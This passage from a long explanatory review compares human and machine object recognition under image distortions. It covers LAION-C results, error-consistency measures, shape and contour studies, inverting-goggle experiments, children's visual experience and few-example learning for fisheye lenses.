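Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two observers whose errors are independent. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then pₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, pₑ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the images, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

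The measure ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a chair a boat and a model calls it a cat, that still counts as agreement.

Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can be. If one observer is right 95% of the time and another 55% of the time, they can agree on at most 60% of the images, even if the second gets wrong every image that the first gets wrong. Chance alone would produce 54.5% agreement, so κ can be no higher than 0.12. A low κ can therefore mean that two observers use different cues or that one is much more accurate than the other.

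### People against three networks in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human responses in twelve experiments, one for each way of altering the pictures. Most experiments had five or six participants, but the one on colour had three. They compared people with three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary photographs.

People and networks did about equally well on pictures in greyscale or with their colours swapped for opposite ones. People had a small lead when the team lowered the contrast, disturbed the positions of light and dark patterns, or gave every picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail. Their lead was larger for uniform noise, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, rotation by quarter turns, and all three "eidolon" settings, which scramble local detail. The gap was therefore widest on some of the changes that damage or move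 local structure.

As the images became more distorted, all three networks also increasingly chose from only a few categories, while people continued to use all 16 fairly evenly. The categories the networks chose most depended on the distortion. With phase noise, for example, ResNet-152 mostly answered "dog" or "bird". The team measured how evenly answers were spread using entropy, which reaches its maximum of four bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally often, and would be one bit for an observer who answered "dog" half the time and "bird" the other half. Flattening a network's probabilities and choosing answers at random in proportion to them would spread the answers more evenly, but the researchers found that this greatly reduced accuracy.

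Dodge and Karam had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with blurred and noisy photographs of dogs. Their networks matched or beat people on clear pictures but did much worse than people on distorted ones, and the networks' errors correlated little with people's. Telling breeds apart depends on small details, which blur and noise remove first, so the test was hard for both people and networks. The 2018 experiments showed that the human advantage also applied to everyday categories.

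Within a few years, better models had closed most of that gap. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) recorded 85,120 trials with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The models they tested varied in design, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from about a million images to a billion. The best models outperformed people, who saw each image only briefly, on most of the 17 sets. They still failed on different images than people did, although models trained on far more data often agreed with people somewhat more.

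The 2021 result doesn't show whether large models had become more robust or had simply trained on similar pictures.

### Distortions designed to be unfamiliar

LAION-C was an attempt to separate these explanations by using distortions too artificial to occur often online. LAION, in the name, is a huge collection of captioned web images on which many models have trained. The benchmark has six distortions, each at five strengths:

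- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from tiles, each of them a piece of some other photograph with a similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws it as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched slides rectangular regions sideways and pulls the red, green and blue channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the picture in a 14-by-14 checkerboard pattern.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
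- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

Even at their mildest, the shapes cover about 62% of the object and the stickers 66%. At full strength, both cover more than 90%.

The team offers three pieces of evidence that the benchmark is new to web-trained models. They searched LAION for the distortions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. Models that all scored well on ImageNet-C differed widely in their scores on LAION-C. Finally, on a standard measure that uses a network's features to compare image collections, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

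Models may still have seen similar distortions in training. A distance between whole collections is a poor way to detect rare images, and the web does contain photo mosaics and glitch art. Mintun and colleagues found that a network could learn to handle a distortion from a very small share of its training images, so even rare examples may be enough to make a distortion familiar. But the six distortions are much less common online than blur or JPEG compression, which makes LAION-C a better test of unfamiliar input than earlier benchmarks.

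The benchmark applies all 30 combinations to 4,368 photographs, which gives about 131,000 images. The researchers tested 58 vision models on it. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced, on a subset of 48,000 images. They recruited 20 students for comparison and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The remaining 19 each labelled 600 images, for 11,400 trials in total, and earned a small bonus for every block in which they got more than 90% right.

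The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models for which the paper lists full results. The last two columns show the accuracy of ViT-H, a large transformer, before and after the team fine-tuned it on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
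|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Without any special training, the best model beat the best person on four of the six distortions, came within half a point on Glitched, and was four points behind on Mosaic. The strongest model overall, a very large transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. The paper calls this a paradigm shift, since people had previously outperformed models.

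The fine-tuning test shows how much usable information people and models without this training were missing. After training on about 336,000 distorted photographs, ViT-H's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses cues that no person would. They present its results as an upper limit on benchmark accuracy and warn against training on the benchmark to raise a score.

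### What the best scores hide

EVA-G's lead over people comes almost entirely from three of the six distortions, which cover the object or change its brightness in blocks but leave the visible parts where they were. On these, EVA-G, one of the strongest vision models in the study, averaged 77.2%, while the average student scored 38.8%. The other three, Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, break up edges and textures across the whole picture. On these, EVA-G averaged 57.7%, the average student scored 55.1% and the best students scored 64.0%. At the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

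The overall average therefore depends on which distortions the team selected. The researchers started with a larger pool and kept distortions that were hard enough for models and varied in difficulty for people. They also say they did not want to limit the test to things people are good at. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to rank models, but with two more distortions like Mosaic and two fewer like Luminance Checkerboard, the same models and people could have had similar averages.

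The "best person" score is also calculated differently from the "best model" score. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the top score on each distortion is the best of about six people, and the best person's overall average of 55.2% combines scores from at least three people. Each person's score on a distortion is based on about 300 pictures, so its margin of error is nearly six points either way. If all six people in a group were equally good, luck alone would put the top scorer three or four points above the average. A model's score is based on more than 20,000 pictures and hardly depends on luck, but the researchers had about 60 models to choose from. People may also have missed a few correct answers because they had only two seconds to find the right icon among 16.

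The average person, however, does better than an ordinary model. A well-trained ResNet-50, which is still widely used, scored 19.9% on LAION-C, less than half the human average. Nine of the 16 conventional classifiers with full results scored below the average person. An engineer who reads that models now outperform people on unfamiliar distortions would still need to check whether the model in their product is one of the few that do.

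The team believes that when stickers cover 90% of the object, some models identify the picture from what remains of the background, a shortcut like recognising cows by the grass around them. The researchers also suggest that masked training, in which a model learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, prepared some models for covered objects. If so, the two distortions that cover objects are more familiar to those models than they seem.

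Error consistency (κ) between people and models was low, between about 0 and 0.4 according to the paper's main text and between 0.15 and 0.45 according to a figure caption. The researchers conclude that the models use different strategies from people and have not become more human-like since 2021. That may be right, but κ is weak evidence for it here because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. Overall accuracy was 67.5% for EVA-G and 47.0% for people, so κ could not exceed about 0.6 even if people failed on every image that EVA-G got wrong. On Luminance Checkerboard alone, the limit would be about 0.06.

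Combining easy and hard images, by contrast, raises κ. If two observers get nearly all the mildly distorted pictures right and nearly all the strongly distorted ones wrong, they agree very often even if they share no strategy. The description of the method suggests that the team calculated one κ per model across all the images, which would have this effect. Each picture also had only one human response, so the study can't be used to measure how well people agree with one another, which is the natural benchmark for a model.

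### When only the outline is left

Kato, He and colleagues published a comparison of people and image recognition networks in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, and the results favored people. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 altered images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall shape.

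The networks did consistently worse than people when recognition depended on overall shape alone, and no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* quotes the team describing people's use of overall shape as still unmatched. Models trained on both images and text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the team disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

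In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly. Most of the networks failed completely and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" and "chain mail".

Those answers are all ImageNet categories, and they make some sense, since a cat-shaped area full of crosses is in one sense a picture of crosses. A person who has been naming animals and objects will assume that the outline matters, but nobody can explain the task to an ordinary classifier. Some of its errors may therefore come from labeling the pattern inside the outline instead of the object the outline shows.

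Differences in the task cannot explain the whole gap between people and networks, though. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, 2026) tested five high-performing networks and a group of people on computer-generated objects whose shape and surface texture belonged to different categories. When the only shape information was the outer contour, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for the texture. The networks had no such instruction, but they would have scored only 61% even with credit for either answer.

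Broken outlines give a similar result. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than a thousand models on images of objects reduced to disconnected pieces of contour. People stayed highly accurate even when the outline was in many fragments, while most models were close to chance. The exceptions were models trained on the largest datasets, of around five billion images, which began to approach human accuracy. This suggests that a standard network can learn to join contours from enough data.

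*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also found large differences between models. It used pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements; one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Several recent transformers did well, including DINOv2 and some models trained on images with text, while many older networks did badly. The paper argues against treating shape and texture as competing cues, and reports that the usual scores comparing reliance on shape and texture shift when only the image's background changes.

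People don't depend on the overall outline either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues tested people and a standard ResNet-50. People were right 96.5% of the time when global shape was suppressed, and the network 83.2%. When local shape was suppressed, people's accuracy dropped to 76.3% and the network's to 27.6%. People also use the small pieces of outline that the network relies on, but can use other cues when those are missing. That flexibility explains the human results better than a simple preference for silhouettes does, and it would be useful under a lens that spoils only some cues.

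### Unusual poses and viewing time

Objects in unusual poses are closer to what cameras capture in practice. A chair lying on its back has an unfamiliar outline even in an unaltered picture, as does a chair at the edge of a fisheye frame. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that people recognised such objects very well when they had enough time. Leading vision networks did much worse on unusual poses than on ordinary ones, including EVA, the family that did best on LAION-C. The general-purpose models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 also did much worse. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and performed well.

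When the researchers shortened the viewing time, human accuracy fell to the level of the networks. People apparently need extra processing time to recognize an object in an odd pose. It is unclear how they use that time, but they might mentally rotate the object, check it part by part, or make a guess and look again. Even with short viewing times, people made different errors from the networks, so a hurried person isn't equivalent to a network that processes the picture once.

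In the 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and people still beat the networks on noise, blur and rotation. Some of the human advantage on those distortions must therefore come from the first glance. But the networks were much weaker than EVA, and people given the same brief viewing would probably do worse than the best current models.

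Extra time has not so far helped models as it helps people. In VLM-RobustBench, written reasoning gave vision-language models little or no benefit on distorted pictures, and in DistortBench it lowered most scores. A model that writes out its reasoning usually works from features it has already extracted, whereas a person can look at the picture again. Some newer systems can crop and enlarge an image as they work, which is closer to a second look, but the pose experiment dates from 2024 and did not include them. Gemini's result shows that even then, not all models were weak on unusual poses.

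### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict between LAION-C and the silhouette study comes from differences in what each distortion leaves in the picture. Stickers leave scattered pieces of real texture and background in their original places, while a silhouette removes all texture and keeps a complete outline. A model that adds up many small local cues should do well on images with stickers and badly on silhouettes, so both findings could hold for the same model. A person who can follow an outline should do the reverse.

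The studies also differ in which models they describe. LAION-C's main conclusion concerns the best of about 60 models, while the silhouette and contour studies mostly describe how hundreds of networks behaved, including small and old ones. In LAION-C's figures, more than half of the conventional classifiers with full results scored lower than the average person, so a summary of "most models" would have favoured people there too. The newest models may have improved further, since GPT-6 Astra has outscored people on spatial judgements in ordinary photographs.

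None of these experiments used fisheye images or any other smooth lens warp. Glitched is the closest of the LAION-C distortions because it moves parts of the picture, but it slides rectangular blocks sideways and leaves sharp breaks between them, whereas a lens bends outlines without breaking them.

Based on the results on outlines and local shape, strong models should match people on objects near the middle of a fisheye frame, where local cues survive. People might keep an advantage near the edge, where those cues change most but the outline stays in one piece. This is only an extrapolation and could be wrong in either direction. Shrinking hurts people as well as models, and web-trained models have probably seen some fisheye pictures.

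Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could warp photographs from the same 16 categories at several values of ξ, with the object at the centre in some and near the edge in others, and show them to people both for 200 milliseconds with a mask and for 2.5 seconds. They would need to keep the object's size in pixels the same in both positions. Error consistency would be informative if several people labelled each picture and the researchers calculated κ separately for each value of ξ. The researchers should also ask participants how often they look at doorbell or action-camera footage, because fisheye pictures may be no more novel to some of them than to a web-trained model.

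## How people adapt to distorted vision and learn from few examples

People have three separate abilities that are relevant here: recognising an object through a new distortion at first sight, adjusting perception and movement to a lasting distortion, and learning a new category from one or a few examples. The common claim that people need only a few examples where a model needs retraining does not distinguish between them. Laboratory comparisons of people and models have mostly measured recognition at first sight. People take longer to adjust to a lasting distortion, and their ability to learn new categories from few examples depends on a great deal of earlier experience.

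### Living with inverting lenses

In the best-known experiment on lasting distortion, the psychologist Stratton was his own only subject. *Vision without inversion of the retinal image* (1897) describes the week he spent looking through lenses that turned the scene upside down and swapped left and right. He wore a blindfold whenever the lenses were off. According to *The world is upside down*, a history of the later goggle experiments at the University of Innsbruck, he was the first researcher to study how people adapt to altered vision in this way.

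By the seventh day Stratton rarely moved a hand in the wrong direction, but he still misjudged distances. When he reached for a friend's hand, he put his own too high. He could strike the fingers of one hand with the other more accurately when he closed his eyes than when he watched. Through the lenses, things near his hands appeared at the top of his view, where faraway things had always been, so he reached too far. On the eighth day he still hesitated over which hand to use.

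Taking the lenses off caused new errors. Stratton turned the wrong way to avoid chairs and walked into them, and he stepped up for a staircase that was almost 30 centimetres away. The familiar scene looked bewildering for several hours, and the floor still seemed to slope the next morning.

All of these errors were in locating objects or working out how to reach them. Stratton still recognised the bed, the fire and the chair. His diary is weak evidence about recognition, though, because he lived among familiar furniture and nobody scored his answers.

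Stratton also wrote that everything looked right side up as long as he felt his body was where he saw it. When the old sense of his body came back, he seemed to be looking at the scene with his body upside down. Many later readers took this to mean that vision itself turns upright within a week.

A team at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt tested that idea in a study published in 1999. Four men in their twenties, three of them members of the team, wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days and saw only through them. By the third day they could walk without a stick. Later they rode bicycles and found their way around a crowded department store. Fine movements stayed slow, and on the last day the men still needed twice as long as before the experiment to build an object out of bricks.

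None of the four reported that his vision had turned upright, and the team checked this with a test of shading. A disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, because people expect light to come from above, and the same disc upside down looks like a hollow. Until the end, three of the men gave answers that fit an inverted image, while the fourth gave mixed answers from the fifth day on. Brain scans showed no sign of a reversal either. Each part of the early visual cortex responds to a particular part of the view, and this mapping did not change.

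The experiment had only four participants, and three of them knew its purpose. But earlier work had not established upright vision either. Only two of the five classic experiments with inverting goggles, one of them Stratton's, had led to reports of it.

Things generally stayed recognisable through the goggles, but text and clocks were harder to read. The men with mirrors needed four days before they could read a clock correctly. For as long as they wore the goggles, all four participants read ordinary text more slowly than text printed upside down, which the goggles turned upright. Orientation helps define a letter or a clock reading, as with the handwritten 6 and 9, but it does not define an object such as a chair.

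The goggle experiments therefore mostly measured how people relearn to act. An image classifier doesn't control movement, so its task is closer to the part that gave the men little trouble. Inversion is also a simple distortion that keeps straight lines straight and shapes intact, whereas a fisheye lens bends many straight lines and changes shapes.

### Minutes of skewed film

The distortion from ordinary glasses is closer to that of a fisheye lens. Progressive lenses, which let older people focus at any distance, also distort shapes, especially towards the sides. *An objective measurement approach to quantify the perceived distortions of spectacle lenses* (Sauer, Künstle and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a "swim effect", in which the surroundings seem unstable, and notes that it causes many wearers discomfort.

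Habtegiorgis, Rifai and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to Skew Distortions of Natural Scenes*, studied this kind of distortion on a screen, without glasses. They skewed a film by moving the pixel at (x, y) to

(x − y tan θ, y − x tan θ),

with θ set to 25° for a left skew and −25° for a right skew. At this setting the picture stretches by 47% along one diagonal and shrinks by 47% along the other, which is much more than a slight slant.

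Ten people used one eye to watch a film skewed to the left or right. After three minutes, they judged whether checkerboards leaned left or right, watching 15 more seconds of film after each one. After a right-skewed film, a checkerboard with some right skew looked undistorted, and after a left-skewed film, one with some left skew did. At 20 frames per second, the first three minutes showed them 3,600 pictures, without labels or feedback. Test-time adaptation aims for a similar adjustment in a classifier.

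In a second experiment, another group of ten watched each film for eight minutes in one part of their view while an eye tracker checked that they looked straight ahead. The team then measured the effect in a different part, where it was 86.5% as large on average. The brain had evidently adjusted to the skew in general, not just where it had been shown.

A correction that spreads like this could be a problem with a real lens, whose distortion varies across the view. Progressive lenses, for example, skew the left and right sides in opposite directions. Sauer, Wahl and Rifai (2020), in *Parallel Adaptation to Spatially Distinct Distortions*, showed ten people opposite skews in different parts of their view, and report that people can adapt to both at once. Human adaptation therefore seems to have a local component as well as a general one, and adapting to a fisheye lens would require the local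 one.

These studies measured what looks undistorted or which way something seems to move. None tested object naming, so they do not show that a few minutes of exposure improves recognition.

### One example of a new character

The standard evidence that people learn categories from a single example comes from handwriting. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person saw one unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all in someone else's handwriting. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 13.5% for a standard convolutional network and 8.0% for a convolutional network designed to compare pairs of images.

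The researchers' program did slightly better than people, with an error of 3.3%. It treats a character as a series of pen strokes and works out which strokes probably produced the example. It then calculates how likely the same strokes are to have produced each candidate. The program had already learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw and join strokes, so the one example was not its only training data. The people also had prior experience, since they had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

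Neural networks improved quickly on an easier version of the test, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets. Researchers trained them on thousands of small one-example tests so that they practised learning new characters instead of memorising specific ones. Several passed 95% accuracy within two years. In the original version, the characters come from the same alphabet and look more alike. One of these networks was still wrong about 14% of the time on that version when Lake and colleagues reviewed progress in 2019. These results predate today's general-purpose models and come from clean line drawings without lens distortion.

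Some ability to generalise from one object appears in infancy. *Perception of an object's global shape* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2022) tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. Each infant saw an unfamiliar object until they lost interest, then saw other new objects whose parts varied. A model based on an object's skeleton, the set of lines running through the middle of its parts, best fitted how the infants grouped these objects. Relying on the skeleton would help an infant generalise across many changes to an object's surface, although a strong lens warp bends the skeleton too.

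The ability to make sense of a degraded picture from one example takes much longer to develop. A two-tone image is a photograph reduced to patches of black and white. Many adults see only blotches until they are shown the original, and then they see the object. Recognizing the object this way is perhaps the closest laboratory counterpart to learning a new distortion from one example. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (2024), children aged four and five made large errors on such images even after seeing the original. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to some other patch with a hat-like outline.

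### What a child has already seen

An adult who learns a letter from one drawing has already had decades of visual experience, which is also part of that person's training. A fair test would compare that experience with the images used to train a model.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, reasoned that if robustness comes from a huge amount of experience, young children should have little robustness. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. Some pictures had salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of their pixels, and others had eidolon scrambling.

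Children aged four to six named fewer objects than adults, even in clear pictures. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, for example, compared with 97% for adults. But distortion lowered both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. The children also did better on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Models trained on far larger collections matched and sometimes beat the adults.

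The choice of pictures favoured people, because the team used only those that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Only three adults took part in each experiment, and neither distortion resembles a lens warp.

To compare the visual experience of people and models, the team estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds. At 2.56 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second, that makes 254 million. Many fixations show almost the same scene, so the researchers think 10.6 to 84.8 million images is more realistic. In the table, the low count for models is the number of different training images, and the high count includes repeats. The low count for people assumes a new image about every eight seconds, and the high count includes every fixation.

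| Observer | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 | 10.6 million | 254 million |
| Teenager aged 14 | 32 million | 779 million |
| Adult aged 28 | 84 million | 2.0 billion |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

SWAG was about as robust as the teenagers but had processed roughly nine times as many images, even if every fixation counts as a separate image for the teenagers. Huber and colleagues conclude that humans need much less data to become robust. But the size of this advantage depends on how images are counted. BiT-M was about as robust as a child of six or seven, and it was trained on 14 million different photographs, which may be no more images than a child that age has seen.

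The paper's lowest estimate for a five-year-old, 4.2 million images, also seems to be wrong. The researchers describe it as one new image per minute, but 99 million seconds is only 1.7 million minutes. They appear to have divided the number of fixations, rather than seconds, by 60. Correcting this would make children look more efficient.

The same calculation suggests that people need a lot of visual experience to adapt to goggles. An adult who is awake for 16.5 hours a day and makes 3.4 fixations per second makes about 200,000 fixations daily. The men in Frankfurt had made around 400,000 before the day they could walk without a stick. Berenguel-Baeta and colleagues fine-tuned their segmentation network on 5,600 fisheye images. These numbers are evidence against the idea that people adjust to lasting distortion after only a few examples. They do not show that the network learned faster, because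 learning to walk and learning to label pixels are different tasks, and successive fixations overlap heavily.

People and models also learn from different kinds of visual experience. The journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) points out that people usually choose where to look to learn the most, while models often train on random web images. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) reviews recordings from cameras worn on infants' heads. Infants under three months old see faces for more than 15 minutes of each waking hour. One- and two-year-olds instead see other people's hands, which are holding or moving an object in over 85% of the images that contain hands.

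Toddlers see few different cups, but they see the same cup from many angles and distances. This might be better preparation for recognizing a cup through a lens that tilts and squeezes its image than seeing millions of photographs of different cups. To test this, researchers could train one network on many views of a few objects and another on single views of many objects, then compare the two on fisheye images.

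### Younger children and broken outlines

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five on outline drawings that were complete, perturbed or missing parts. Each drawing appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds between two masks, and the child chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition and at every speed. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every speed only when the outlines were complete.

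The team compared the children with several networks. They trained six types of small classifier on each network's features, using between 5 and 300 photographs, and kept each network's best result. The networks rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. Networks generally did better if they had feedback connections or were trained on more varied images.

The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), found that models matched children only after training on more object examples than a child could experience. Temple University (2025) quotes Ayzenberg, who works there, as saying that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI". The results support this for recognizing objects from sparse outlines, which many models do poorly. They don't show that the same gap exists for fisheye photographs, which keep texture and small pieces of outline.

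### Evolution and the order of experience

Children might be robust at such an early age because evolution has already provided much of the ability. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026) found signs of categories in the brains of two-month-olds. According to Henry, in *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, the team scanned 130 infants while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and could predict the category from their brain activity.

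By two months, though, an infant who is awake for 11.5 hours a day has had about 690 hours of visual experience, or 2.5 million seconds, so the finding can't separate what the infants inherited from what they learned. A similar question arises for networks, since even an untrained network's design can capture some information about objects, and training then adds to it.

Animal experiments can control early visual experience in ways that would be unethical with children. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), newborn chicks that saw objects only as line drawings still recognised them no better than chance after more than 100 hours. Chicks raised with objects that had normal surfaces learned to recognise them from new viewpoints. Chicks may inherit a good deal of visual machinery, but they also needed suitable visual input to learn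 to recognise objects.

The order of the input may also matter. Infants first see a blurred, faded, low-contrast world that sharpens over the years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs that were similarly degraded at first and gradually improved, on a schedule based on measurements of people from birth to age 25.

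One ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million images classified images by shape rather than texture 90% of the time when the two conflicted, compared with 34% after standard training. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs (65% against 63%). When the team used the same levels of degradation in random order, the model relied less on shape, so the sequence contributed to the effect. Most of the effect came from the gradual rise in contrast rather than from the blur that earlier work had focused on.

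Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to image corruptions. Mummadi and colleagues found that a preference for shape doesn't guarantee this in networks. Still, Lu's results suggest that some of the human advantage could come from how training proceeds, which engineers can copy without collecting billions of images.

### Few examples for a model with experience

If people's few examples come on top of long experience, a comparable test for a model is to give a few more images to one already trained on many. Jang and Tong (2025) did this in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*. They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, reduced the contrast and added noise. Twenty people trained on these pictures over four sessions. Six convolutional networks, already trained on clear ImageNet photographs, trained on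 the same 800.

Jang and Tong tested people and networks on photographs that had not appeared in training, measuring how much of the signal in a picture had to come from the object for them to recognise it. Before training, people did far better than the networks. Both improved with training, after which the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Fifty noisy examples per category were enough to bring a previously trained network to about the level of a person trained on the same number. The networks may have had more practice, however, by going through the pictures many more times than the people did.

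In a second experiment, two groups of 16 people trained on noisy pictures, one group only on animals and the other only on objects such as teapots and sofas. All 16 in the animal group became better at recognising new animals, and 13 of the 16 in the object group became better at recognising new objects. Neither group improved on the other group's kind of picture, which shows that people, too, can learn to handle a distortion for some categories but not others.

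The networks did improve on the categories left out of this training, though less than on the others. They probably improved on the left-out categories because they had more to learn about noise in general than people did. When the team first trained them on mild noise until they matched untrained people, further training helped only with the categories they had practised on, as it did for people. The team examined one network layer by layer and found that the general benefit arose in the early layers and the category-specific benefit in the later ones.

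Training for a new lens might work in the same two stages. Simulated warps could teach a model the general effect of lenses, and a small set of labelled images from the actual camera could then adapt it to that lens. Consistent with this idea, the detector that Su and colleagues adapted to fisheye images was nearly as precise with about 1,500 labelled images as with 6,000. But Jang and Tong tested only noise, so the comparison with lenses is still a guess.

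Vision-language models can also use examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The user puts a few labelled pictures into the prompt before the question, and attention lets the model use them when it answers. Three fisheye photographs labelled "chair" might be enough for a model to recognise a chair whose legs look bent. However, examples cannot restore detail that the model lost when it turned the picture into tokens, so they would probably help more with unfamiliar shapes than with very small objects.

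A test of this would need to separate learning about the lens from learning about the task. Researchers could ask a model about the same fisheye pictures with no examples, with labelled ordinary photographs, and with labelled fisheye photographs from the same camera. If the ordinary photographs raised accuracy as much as the fisheye ones, the model would have learned only what kind of answer to give. Researchers could also give people the same test and examples, to compare how well people and the model learn a new lens from a few pictures.
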